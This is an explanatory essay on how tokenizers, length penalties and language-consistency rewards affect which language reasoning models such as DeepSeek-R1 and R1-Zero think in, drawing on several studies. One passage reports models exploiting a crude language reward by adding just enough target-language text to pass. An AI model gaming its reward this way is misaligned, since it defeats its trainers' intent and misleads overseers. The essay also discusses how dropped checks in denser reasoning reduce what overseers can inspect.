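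Serval's counts for current tokenizers show how much the number of tokens a language needs still depends on the developer's tokenizer. The table gives the number of tokens in each translation of the news articles divided by the number in the English original. The OpenAI column is for the tokenizer used by GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, and the Claude column is for the one used by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. Serval measured Claude only on Chinese and French.

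| Language | OpenAI | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Tekken | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.26 | – |
| French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.30 | – |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 | – |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 | – |

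Chinese needs fewer tokens than English only with DeepSeek's tokenizer, and only by 5%. That would save 100 tokens on a 2,000-token chain, which would offset an accuracy loss of at most 0.2 percentage points under a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. With the other tokenizers in the table, a length penalty pushes a model that reasons in Chinese toward English. The push is stronger for most other languages. Across the 124 translations Serval counted, the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer.

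GPT-4o used far fewer tokens when Lee and colleagues told it to respond in Chinese. Its tokenizer uses about a quarter more tokens for Chinese than for equivalent English, at least on news, so a denser language can't explain the drop. GPT-4o must have left out more content, which may also be why its accuracy fell.

These averages leave some room for language mixing to save tokens. Suppose half the phrases in a chain take 20% fewer tokens in Chinese than in English and half take 20% more. The two languages then tie overall, but a model that picked the one with fewer tokens for each phrase would save 10%. To save this much, a model would have to switch languages often, and the switches should be to the language that needs fewer tokens for the phrase. News is also an imperfect guide to mathematics, where much of the text is numbers and symbols that take the same number of tokens in any language.

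Token ratios can't be compared between companies either. Claude's tokenizer splits all text into smaller pieces and used about 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while most others used 52,000 to 54,000. Its ratio of 1.15 for Chinese therefore means many more tokens than Qwen3's 1.03.

### Changing the tokenizer instead of the language

Developers can also shorten reasoning chains by changing the tokenizer, without changing how the model writes. Ordinary tokenizers don't let a token cross a space, so "of the" takes at least two tokens. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, removed that restriction for the later merges. Their tokenizer has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but needed 6.1% fewer tokens for English, a slightly larger saving than DeepSeek's tokenizer gets on Chinese.

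The gain varied with how a language uses spaces. In a smaller test, multi-word tokens shortened Hindi text by 14% but text in Marathi, a related language, by only 3%. Arimbur and colleagues attribute this to Hindi's many short grammatical words, which in Marathi are often attached to the noun or verb. Khmer, Burmese and Tibetan are written without spaces between words and gained little.

Each new token takes up a place in the vocabulary. Arimbur and colleagues tripled the tokenizer's training text for 44 languages that it still compressed less well than GPT-4o's tokenizer did. Their tokenizer then overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but fell behind in eight where it had been ahead, and English text needed slightly more tokens. Doubling the vocabulary avoids some of these trade-offs but makes the model larger. They measured only compression, and they cite earlier work in which using fewer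 tokens did not alone improve the model.

A model trained with a length penalty should keep the normal spelling of any words it doesn't drop, because abbreviating them may not save tokens. A common word such as "tomorrow" is usually a single token, so removing letters saves nothing. "Tmrw" may take more tokens, because the tokenizer has probably never merged that string. Dropping whole words does save tokens, unless a multi-word token already covers them.

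### What redundancy does

A letter of written English carries about 1.0 to 1.5 bits when context is taken into account, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. It would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and unrelated to their neighbours. The difference is redundancy, which *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* describes as regularity that makes the next character easier to predict and the text easier to compress.

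The same regularity lets a reader repair mistakes. Someone who reads "the meeting is on Tusday" knows what the writer meant, because "Tusday" isn't a word and only one day is close to it. "Two dogs were barking" marks the plural three times, so a listener who misses the "s" still knows there was more than one dog. If a company gives each of 10,000 messages its own four-digit number, four digits are just enough, so typing 4277 instead of 4271 produces another valid message and nothing reveals the mistake. Adding a fifth digit, chosen so that the five always sum to a multiple of ten, would reveal any single mistyped digit, but it would make each message 25% longer without adding information.

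Human languages need some of their redundancy because rooms are noisy and people mishear. A model reads back exactly the tokens it wrote, so it has less use for this kind of redundancy, which supports the argument that training would remove it. But the model can still miscalculate, and random sampling sometimes produces a poor token. Later steps then build on the mistake unless something else in the text conflicts with it.

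A shorter chain of reasoning has fewer places to go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful mistake, a chain of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none, and a chain of 144 tokens has an 87% chance. But the error rate per token probably won't stay the same in a denser code, since each token carries more of the reasoning and mistakes are harder to notice. Which effect is larger depends on the task. A model could drop every "the" and still check its arithmetic, because the useful redundancy in reasoning is likely to be in its content, such as a second calculation of the same result, more than in its grammar.

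A person overseeing the model depends on redundancy more than the model does. The overseer hasn't computed the intermediate results and may not know which of two meanings a clipped phrase had. Connecting words such as "because" and "unless" are often informative to the reader even though the writer could predict them.

### Languages designed to be dense or exact

Some people have invented languages to improve on natural ones. Ithkuil, which John Quijada published in 2004, uses a few long words to express distinctions that would take a clause in English, but it is so intricate that nobody is known to speak it fluently. Lojban is based on formal logic and gives every sentence a single grammatical structure. It is designed to be precise, which does not necessarily make it concise, because a sentence often has to state more to rule out other readings.

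The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein imagined an extremely dense language, Speedtalk, in *Gulf* (1949). One speech sound stands for a whole word and one word for a sentence, and its speakers also think faster. A basic vocabulary of 850 words would need 850 sounds that people can tell apart, whereas the languages in the study by Coupé and colleagues have from 25 to somewhat over 40 sounds. A Speedtalk sound could carry up to 9.7 bits, compared with at most about 5.3 for one of 40 sounds. If the trade-off between density and speed held, people would have to say Speedtalk's sounds more slowly and would lose much of the advantage. A language model can already tell more than 100,000 tokens apart, so it wouldn't have this difficulty with 850.

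In *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, the essayist Gwern asks why special notations have helped mathematics, chemistry and programming so much when general-purpose designed languages haven't made anyone noticeably more rational. He argues that a notation works because it contains knowledge about its field. Practitioners discover which operations come up constantly and give those short symbols, while everything else becomes longer. For example, James Clerk Maxwell first published his theory of electromagnetism as 20 equations. Oliver Heaviside and others gradually reduced these to the familiar four as they learned which parts mattered.

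The four-word Huffman code is a small example of this. It averages 1.75 digits per word in the text it was made for, but 2.25 in a text where all four words are equally common, which is worse than the 2 digits of an unspecialized code. No code can be short for everything, because there are only so many short strings. A general language has to serve every subject, and Gwern argues that the knowledge useful in all of them is too weak to give a large gain.

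Reinforcement learning often concentrates on a few kinds of problem, such as competition mathematics and programming, and a special notation is useful under those conditions. If a model developed one, it should be shortest on problems like those in its training and lose its advantage elsewhere. But mathematicians and programmers already have compact notations that people can read, and these appear in the text the model first learned from. A new code for solving equations would have to improve on algebra, so the possible gain is smaller than a comparison with ordinary prose suggests.

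## Asking models to reason in Chinese, Korean and five other languages

Token counts for translated news suggest that a length penalty would do little to push a model away from English. But those counts compare the same content in each language, and a model reasoning in Korean may not write what it would have written in English. Testing this requires making models reason in other languages and counting the tokens they use.

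*EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025) tested three open models: DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (which the paper lists as Qwen 2.5, QwQ's base model) and Qwen3-235B. The prompts, written in English, told the model to reason in Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Korean or Turkish and to give the final answer in English. The problems came from MATH500 and three American competition sets, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two AIME sets are the hardest. Each model attempted every problem 16 times.

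In the main results, a model solves a problem if at least one of four attempts is both correct and in the requested language. If $c$ of the 16 attempts qualify, the chance that four attempts drawn from them include at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{16-c}{4} \Big/ \binom{16}{4}$$

This is a lenient measure. A model that succeeds in only 4 of its 16 attempts scores 73%.

The table shows R1's results, averaged over the four sets. The last column is the accuracy lost divided by the tokens saved, which is the penalty at which switching from English breaks even.

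| Language | Average tokens | Change in tokens | Problems solved | Relative change in accuracy | Break-even penalty per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | – | 87% | – | – |
| Chinese | 3,009 | −21% | 83% | −4.6% | 0.05 |
| Russian | 3,276 | −14% | 83% | −4.3% | 0.07 |
| Arabic | 2,738 | −28% | 80% | −7.4% | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 3,498 | −8% | 80% | −8.3% | 0.23 |
| Hindi | 3,521 | −8% | 80% | −8.0% | 0.24 |
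| Korean | 2,140 | −44% | 79% | −9.5% | 0.05 |

Spanish is missing because the paper's figures for it conflict. In the summary, R1 is slightly more accurate in Spanish than in English, but in the breakdown by problem set, it is less accurate in Spanish on both AIME sets and no more accurate on the other two.

The two Qwen models often didn't reason in the requested language, so some of their apparent savings are meaningless. QwQ averaged 616 tokens when asked to reason in Korean, 90% below its English average, but only 6% of those attempts were in Korean. R1's results are the most useful because it used the requested language in at least 90% of attempts for every language, and nearly always for Chinese and Korean. Qwen3 also reliably used Chinese and Russian when asked, with 28% and 36% fewer tokens than in English.

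### The price at which switching pays

Switching R1 to Chinese saves 807 tokens but lowers accuracy by four percentage points, so it raises the average reward only if the penalty is above about 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Korean saves about twice as many tokens and loses about twice as much accuracy, so its threshold is nearly the same. Both languages would lower the average reward at the penalty of 0.02 used in the earlier examples and raise it at a penalty of 0.1.

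A penalty of 0.05 is fairly heavy, because it would take 0.19 off the reward for a correct answer of average length in English. A customer can make the same calculation in money. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens cost 0.2 cents, so switching R1 to Chinese or Korean would be worthwhile only if a correct answer were worth less than about 4 cents.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt separately, so accuracy on a single attempt is a better guide than success in at least one of four attempts. Ahuja and colleagues also report single-attempt accuracy, and those results depend heavily on problem difficulty. In the next table, each cell for Chinese and Korean gives the tokens saved, the percentage points of accuracy lost and the resulting break-even penalty per 1,000 tokens.

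| Problem set | English tokens | English accuracy | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,404 | 75% | 259 / 0 / 0 | 531 / 1 / 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 3,571 | 97% | 516 / 1 / 0.02 | 1,503 / 6 / 0.04 |
| AIME 2024 | 5,637 | 78% | 1,526 / 8 / 0.05 | 2,390 / 17 / 0.07 |
| AIME 2025 | 7,979 | 66% | 1,630 / 11 / 0.07 | 3,812 / 20 / 0.05 |

On the easiest problems, R1 loses no measurable accuracy when it reasons in Chinese, so any length penalty would favour Chinese. On AIME 2025, reasoning in Korean nearly halves the tokens but lowers accuracy from 66% to 46%. With a penalty of 0.03, R1 would do best to reason in Chinese on MATH500 and AMC and in English on AIME. If a length penalty did cause a switch in language, the switch should therefore appear first on easy problems.

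These estimates of lost accuracy are rough. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though R1 lost accuracy on both in all seven languages. The English token counts in this breakdown average about 4,650, compared with 3,816 in the summary, although the percentage savings agree. R1's 75% on MATH500 is also suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored above 90% on that set in Ramji and colleagues' experiments. The marking probably rejected many correct answers, which could hide small differences between languages.

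A smaller length penalty would make Qwen3 switch to Chinese. Reasoning in Chinese saved it about 1,700 tokens and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point according to the paper's summary, or about three according to its breakdown, so the threshold is between about 0.006 and 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. I can't narrow that range because the paper reports identical single-attempt accuracies for QwQ and Qwen3, and at least one set must be a mistake. Still, a mild penalty might be enough to favour Chinese in a model that reasons well in it.

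### Denser wording or less reasoning

The savings could mean that Chinese and Korean express the same reasoning in fewer tokens, or that the models wrote less reasoning. Ahuja and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by having GPT-4o translate the non-English chains into English. If the other language were just denser, the translation should be about as long as a chain the model wrote in English for the same problem. On problems the model had solved in both languages, the translations were much shorter. They take this as a sign that the model reasons differently, and more concisely, in other languages.

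In one of their examples, Qwen3 had to simplify √242. In English, it factored the number, reached 11√2 and squared the result to check it. It then went over the factorization again and tried dividing by 11 first to see whether that gave the same answer. In the translated Chinese chain, it factored 242 into 2 × 121 and 121 into 11 × 11, then gave the answer. The Chinese chain left out only repeats and checks, so in the formula $I$ fell and $d$ need not have changed.

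But GPT-4o may have condensed the chains as it translated them. They can run to thousands of tokens, with many repetitions and false starts that a translator could easily leave out. The paper prints the √242 chain only in translation, so a reader can't check whether the Chinese original checked the factors again. A simple control would be to translate English chains into Korean and back and measure how much they shrink, but the paper doesn't describe one.

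Ahuja and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which chain was better, the one written in English or the one translated into English. For R1's Arabic, Korean and Spanish chains, it chose the translation in more than 90% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict. This is weak evidence that nothing important was missing, because the instructions told GPT-4o to reward conciseness and it had done the translations itself.

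Tokenizer ratios help check whether R1's shorter chains contain the same reasoning, without translating them. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose tokenizer uses 70% more tokens for Arabic news than for the same news in English. The same reasoning should therefore take more tokens in Arabic, but R1's chains became 28% shorter. Mathematical notation takes the same number of tokens in any language, so the expected increase is less than 70%, but a decrease is hard to explain unless R1 left things out. For Chinese, the tokenizer accounts for perhaps 5 percentage points of the 21-point reduction.

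*Representation Efficiency in Neural Reasoning*, a blog post by the student researchers Yu, Ma and Liang, reports the same result for a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They took 321 competition problems that the model had solved in both English and Chinese, and counted the tokens in its solutions with five tokenizers. The Chinese solutions were 5% to 9% shorter with every tokenizer. They were 6% shorter with GPT-4o's, even though it needs 26% more tokens for Chinese news than for English, so the Chinese solutions probably contained less content.

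I think the condensing translator is therefore a flaw in the test but not the main explanation of the result.

R1 wrote less, but a model can also write less in English, as GPT-4o did when Lee and colleagues told it to be concise. Under a length penalty, switching to Chinese is therefore worthwhile only if the Chinese is shorter than English that training has already shortened, not just shorter than the wordy English R1 writes by default.

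For someone overseeing the model, the missing checks matter more than the change of language, because checks often show where a model is unsure and translating the reasoning can't bring them back.

### Prompts in Chinese

A popular claim on social media is that writing prompts in Chinese cuts the cost of AI coding by up to 40%. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Mythbuster*, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. In each task, a model has to fix a bug in a real software project so that the project's tests pass. A bilingual engineer translated the task descriptions.

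| Model | Tokens in Chinese relative to English | Success in English | Success in Chinese | Tokens per solved task relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 1.28 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.09 | 36.0% | 26.1% | 1.50 |
| GLM-5 | 0.98 | 64.6% | 55.1% | 1.15 |

The last column, calculated from the others, divides the tokens by the success rate, as Ren and colleagues recommend, because failed attempts cost money too. By this measure, GLM-5's 2% saving in tokens becomes a 15% increase. The differences in success could be partly chance, because the samples are small and the researchers excluded runs that broke down, which left only 39 of the 50 Chinese runs for MiniMax-2.7.

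This test changed the language of the prompt and let the models reason in any language, whereas *EfficientXLang* kept the prompt in English and changed the language of the reasoning. The task description is a tiny part of a coding run, which uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly for code and the record of earlier steps. A 28% increase therefore probably means that the model took more steps, not that Chinese sentences are longer.

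The paper lists reasoning tokens separately, but the breakdown was probably calculated from a single overall ratio. For each model, the ratio of Chinese to English tokens is almost identical for prompt, output and reasoning (1.282 for all three with MiniMax-2.7), and separate counts would hardly ever agree so closely. The study is good evidence against the 40% claim but provides little evidence about how long models reason in Chinese.

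Other comparisons that change the language of the question give equally mixed results. On the competition problems that Yu and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 11% fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, while ChatGPT-5.1 wrote 33% more and Gemini-2.5-Flash 40% more. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, found that a Claude model used the fewest tokens in English. In Thai, it used 2.22 times as many tokens as in English, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower.

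*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a plan for separating these effects. Models would get the same problem with both the question and the reasoning in, say, Korean, then with only the question in Korean, then with both in English. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the reasoning language. The researchers would also fix the token budget and count failures, because a reasoning chain can be short when a model answers too early, is cut off or fails to follow the instruction. The plan calls for 47,520 runs and has no results yet.

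### Why long reasoning is often weaker outside English

R1's losses on AIME fit a wider pattern. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) translated problems into nine languages and compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. They steered the model toward a language by starting its chain of thought with a phrase in that language. They mainly tested small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

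The main difficulty was reasoning in another language rather than understanding the question. The 32-billion-parameter model did almost as well on AIME problems in Chinese, French or Thai as on the English originals when it reasoned in English. When it reasoned in the language of the question, its accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points on average across the nine languages. Its accuracy in each of the nine was no higher than that of a model less than a quarter of its size that read and reasoned in English.

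The length of the reasoning seems to affect whether leaving English lowers accuracy. On a test of general knowledge that needs much shorter chains, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored higher in Chinese and French than in English. Its French chains averaged 1,700 tokens, against 3,100 when it answered the French questions by reasoning in English, so French saved tokens without lowering accuracy. On AIME, reasoning in French also used fewer tokens but was less accurate.

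Chinese chains were longer than English ones, averaging 15,700 tokens on AIME compared with 12,100, whereas R1 itself used fewer tokens in Chinese than in English. Barua and colleagues attribute most differences in length between languages to scripts and tokenizers. Those can't explain much of this gap, because the model uses a Qwen tokenizer, which treats Chinese and English almost equally. So whether Chinese shortens the reasoning depends on the model, even among models trained on the same kind of reasoning.

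Several results suggest that training causes the weakness. Good examples of long reasoning are scarce in most languages. Extra training on mathematics mostly helps reasoning in English and can harm it in other languages. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67% on MATH-500 in French without this training and 21% with it. Its score in Chinese fell by 36 percentage points, although the extra material included Chinese.

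Training can also partly correct this weakness. Barua and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B's base model on 1,000 chains of reasoning, either in English or translated into the language of the test. Average accuracy on MATH-500 in languages other than English was 33% after training on the English chains and 78% after training on the translated ones. The accuracy loss measured by prompting may therefore overstate the loss that would remain after training in the language. If so, the break-even penalty would also fall.

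When a larger model reasoned outside English, 11% of its wrong answers came from faults that had little to do with logic, such as endless repetition or a missing final answer, compared with 0.7% in English. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that forcing a model to reason in a particular language can leave its accuracy unchanged or sharply reduce it. On multiple-choice questions in Korean, one 32-billion-parameter model went from doing 15% of its reasoning in Korean to 97%, and its accuracy stayed at 70%. On questions in Swahili, Qwen3-14B went from 2% to 96% Swahili reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%.

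### Whether training would cause a switch

In all these experiments, a person chose the language of the prompt or the reasoning. For reinforcement learning to favor Chinese or Korean, a model would first have to reason in that language in some attempts without being told to. The break-even values show how much a model would gain by switching, but not whether training would lead it to switch.

Training can change the language a model reasons in without any instruction to switch. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers trained small models on school mathematics in five languages, rewarding correct answers but not brevity. As Llama-3.2-3B trained on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%, with English replacing nearly all of them, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept to Korean on easy problems, but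 its share of Korean words fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder ones.

According to the researchers, the models occasionally tried English, succeeded more often and so received more reward. These models switched to the language they reasoned in best, and the number of tokens it took played no part. Not every model does this. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which covers nine models and 11 training languages, found that the effects of training vary greatly between models and languages.

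For most languages, a length penalty would only strengthen the incentive to reason in English, which is usually more accurate and takes fewer tokens. R1 and Qwen3 are more informative cases in Chinese, because they are more accurate in English but use fewer tokens in Chinese. If researchers trained such a model twice, with and without a length penalty, and only the penalized version drifted into Chinese, the penalty would be the likely cause.

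## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: mixed languages without a length penalty

DeepSeek has in effect run the half of that experiment without a length penalty. In January 2025 the Chinese company released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese even though its reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

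### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained only to predict text, mostly Chinese and English web pages and books. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each.

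The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer, which a program checked, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither part depended on how many tokens the model wrote or which language it used.

DeepSeek did limit the length of each attempt, to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. An attempt that reached the limit before giving an answer presumably received no reward, so there was some pressure against extremely long reasoning. Below the limit, a correct answer received the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 30,000. When DeepSeek doubled the limit, the responses quickly became longer and more accurate.

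Some training methods penalize length by accident. PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, usually subtracts a little reward at each token for departing from a reference model, and these penalties add up over a long response. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this can stop responses from growing. GRPO applies the penalty outside the reward. DeepSeek also gave it a small weight and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero was penalized only for departing from a recent version of itself, not from the human text it had started from.

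The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek found the chains of thought hard to read, and they sometimes combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

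Language mixing can therefore arise without a length penalty. A penalty might still increase it, but mixing in a model trained with one, such as the later DeepSeek-V3.2, isn't evidence by itself that the penalty caused it. R1-Zero would also have gained little from using Chinese under a length penalty, because DeepSeek's tokenizer needs only slightly fewer tokens for Chinese than for English.

### The reports about o1

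In the same month, users noticed that OpenAI's o1 sometimes switched to Chinese partway through its reasoning. Several of their explanations were about efficiency. Gizmodo quoted an online commentator, Raj Mehta, who suggested that o1 might reason in whichever language was most efficient for the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) repeats a comparison by the AI engineer Tiezhen Wang, who prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable.

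Syllables matter to a person doing sums aloud or in their head, but a model writes "7" with the same token in English and Chinese. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Chinese takes more tokens than English. If o1 used that tokenizer too, switching to Chinese probably made its reasoning longer.

Other explanations did not involve length. Ted Xiao, an AI researcher quoted by TechSpot, said that AI companies buy expert reasoning examples from outside data-labelling firms, and that some of those experts may work in Chinese. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said that a model has no notion of separate languages and that "it's all just text to it". Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm any of these explanations, and OpenAI did not immediately explain the behaviour to Gizmodo.

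R1-Zero is more informative because DeepSeek disclosed its rewards. It was trained without purchased reasoning examples or a length penalty, so neither is necessary for a model to start mixing languages. Guzdial's explanation fits it best. If the reward ignores language, it gives the model no incentive to stay in one, and a model trained on so much Chinese text was already likely to produce Chinese words.

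### Readable examples and a reward for one language

DeepSeek wanted a model whose reasoning users could follow, so it trained DeepSeek-R1, starting with thousands of readable chains of thought. To make these, it collected reasoning from R1-Zero and kept attempts that were correct and reasonably well formatted. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. To remove mixed languages, DeepSeek told V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

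R1's readable style is thus partly DeepSeek's choice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style could lead users to trust the model too much.

DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain}}$$

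It added this directly to the rest of the reward. In a 1,000-word chain with English as the target, ten Chinese words lower the reward by 0.01, and a 300-word Chinese passage lowers it by 0.3. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, writing that passage increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points.

Ten stray words could still matter on easy questions, because GRPO divides the differences in reward within a group of attempts by their spread. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but half the chains are entirely in English and the other half are 98% English. Training then favours the all-English half as strongly as it would favour eight correct attempts over eight wrong ones.

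The formula measures which language the text is in, not whether it makes sense. A chain of random English words would earn the full language reward. DeepSeek relied on other steps for overall readability. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it trained on about 600,000 new reasoning examples collected from the model, leaving out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

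To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The chains stayed in one language with the reward and became increasingly mixed without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. A slight drop on one coding test in a small model is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, though later papers often cite the result for that claim. R1 itself scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%), but it also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

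Keeping a model to one language can reduce accuracy more when the model reasons less well in that language. *Think Natively* (2025) compared several ways to train models to reason in the language of the question. Rewarding only accuracy produced the most accurate models, but they never kept to that language and switched to English, as the Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems did. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports the same for models trained on Chinese and on German problems. With a consistency reward, the German model reasoned in German 99.9% of the time but was less accurate.

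Models can also exploit a crude version of this reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models rewarded partly by software that judged only whether a response as a whole was in the target language. The models kept using many English and Chinese words and included just enough of the target language to pass. DeepSeek's formula would have lowered the reward for each of those English and Chinese words.

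### Falling back on stronger languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied when models mix languages. They tested 12 models, including R1 and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, but not R1-Zero. One set of questions, written in six languages, had logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The puzzles had two to eight characters, which gave seven levels of difficulty. The other set had multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages.

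For each chain, they identified the language of every line and calculated the entropy of the mix. The entropy is zero if all the lines are in one language and rises as the lines spread over more languages. For R1 on the puzzles, it was 0.02 when the question was in English, 0.08 in Chinese, 0.22 in Hindi and 0.48 in French. It was only 0.01 for Japanese questions, but a low figure is hard to interpret because a chain entirely in English has the same entropy as one entirely in Japanese.

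Mixing increased with difficulty. In the 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the average entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. The models mixed languages more in science and mathematics than in the humanities, even where they found the questions about equally hard. The final answers were mostly in the language of the question.

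Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of language mattered by blocking every token outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. When the puzzles were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, restricting the model to Latin or Chinese script made it much more accurate. For Hindi, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. When the question was in English, French or Chinese, restricting the model to that language's script made little difference, and restricting it to the other of the two scripts lowered accuracy.

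This suggests that models switch to languages they reason in well. Switching from Hindi to English would also save tokens with most tokenizers, so the direction of the switch doesn't rule out efficiency as a cause. But higher accuracy is enough to explain why training would reinforce the switch, even if training didn't penalize length. DeepSeek offers a similar explanation for R1's tendency to answer in English when asked questions in other languages.

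Wang and colleagues also examined the layers of three of the models with the logit lens, which shows the token each layer would predict if the model stopped there. For Hindi puzzles, most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model favoured tokens in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only near the final layer. As the puzzles got harder, the Latin alphabet became more common in both the layers' predictions and the written reasoning. The correlations were high, from 0.717 to 0.996, but each is based on only seven difficulty levels. Two quantities that both change steadily with difficulty will also correlate whether or not one causes the other.

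### Accuracy with and without mixing

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on English and Chinese. It first compares models from different stages of training on MATH-500 in both languages. English questions produced almost no mixing. The table shows the results for Chinese questions.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with mixing | Switches per problem | Share of tokens in English |
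|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
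| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, with readable examples and the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers triggers language mixing. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but R1-Zero doesn't, because it mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek had trained not to mix them. Li and colleagues suggest that how they generated text could explain this. They always took the most probable token, whereas DeepSeek sampled tokens during training, which gives a less likely Chinese or English word more chances to appear.

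The last two columns show that R1-Zero rarely switched languages but wrote more of its text in English than R1 did, so it must have stayed in English longer each time it switched. R1 inserted many short English phrases. DeepSeek's language reward could have contributed to R1's pattern, because it depends on the share of foreign words, not the number of switches.

Li and colleagues also measured language mixing in versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved during training. The share of responses with mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. At most stages the mixed responses scored higher than the others, so GRPO would have reinforced them, but at step 1,200 they scored lower (0.56 against 0.61). Each percentage probably comes from just 64 responses, since all of them are multiples of 1/64.

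Their main experiment tested whether mixing languages helps. They blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, blocking English raised accuracy, probably because the model had seen many such problems in Chinese.

These results partly conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that keeping to Chinese on Chinese questions did little harm and that allowing both scripts was no better than allowing one. Differences between the models could explain much of the conflict. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77% of Chinese problems, while two of the models trained on R1's output did so on 21% to 24%, so blocking English removed less from their reasoning. The tasks also differed. A logic puzzle needs few technical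 terms, but a model solving a mathematics problem in Chinese may work best with a theorem's English name.

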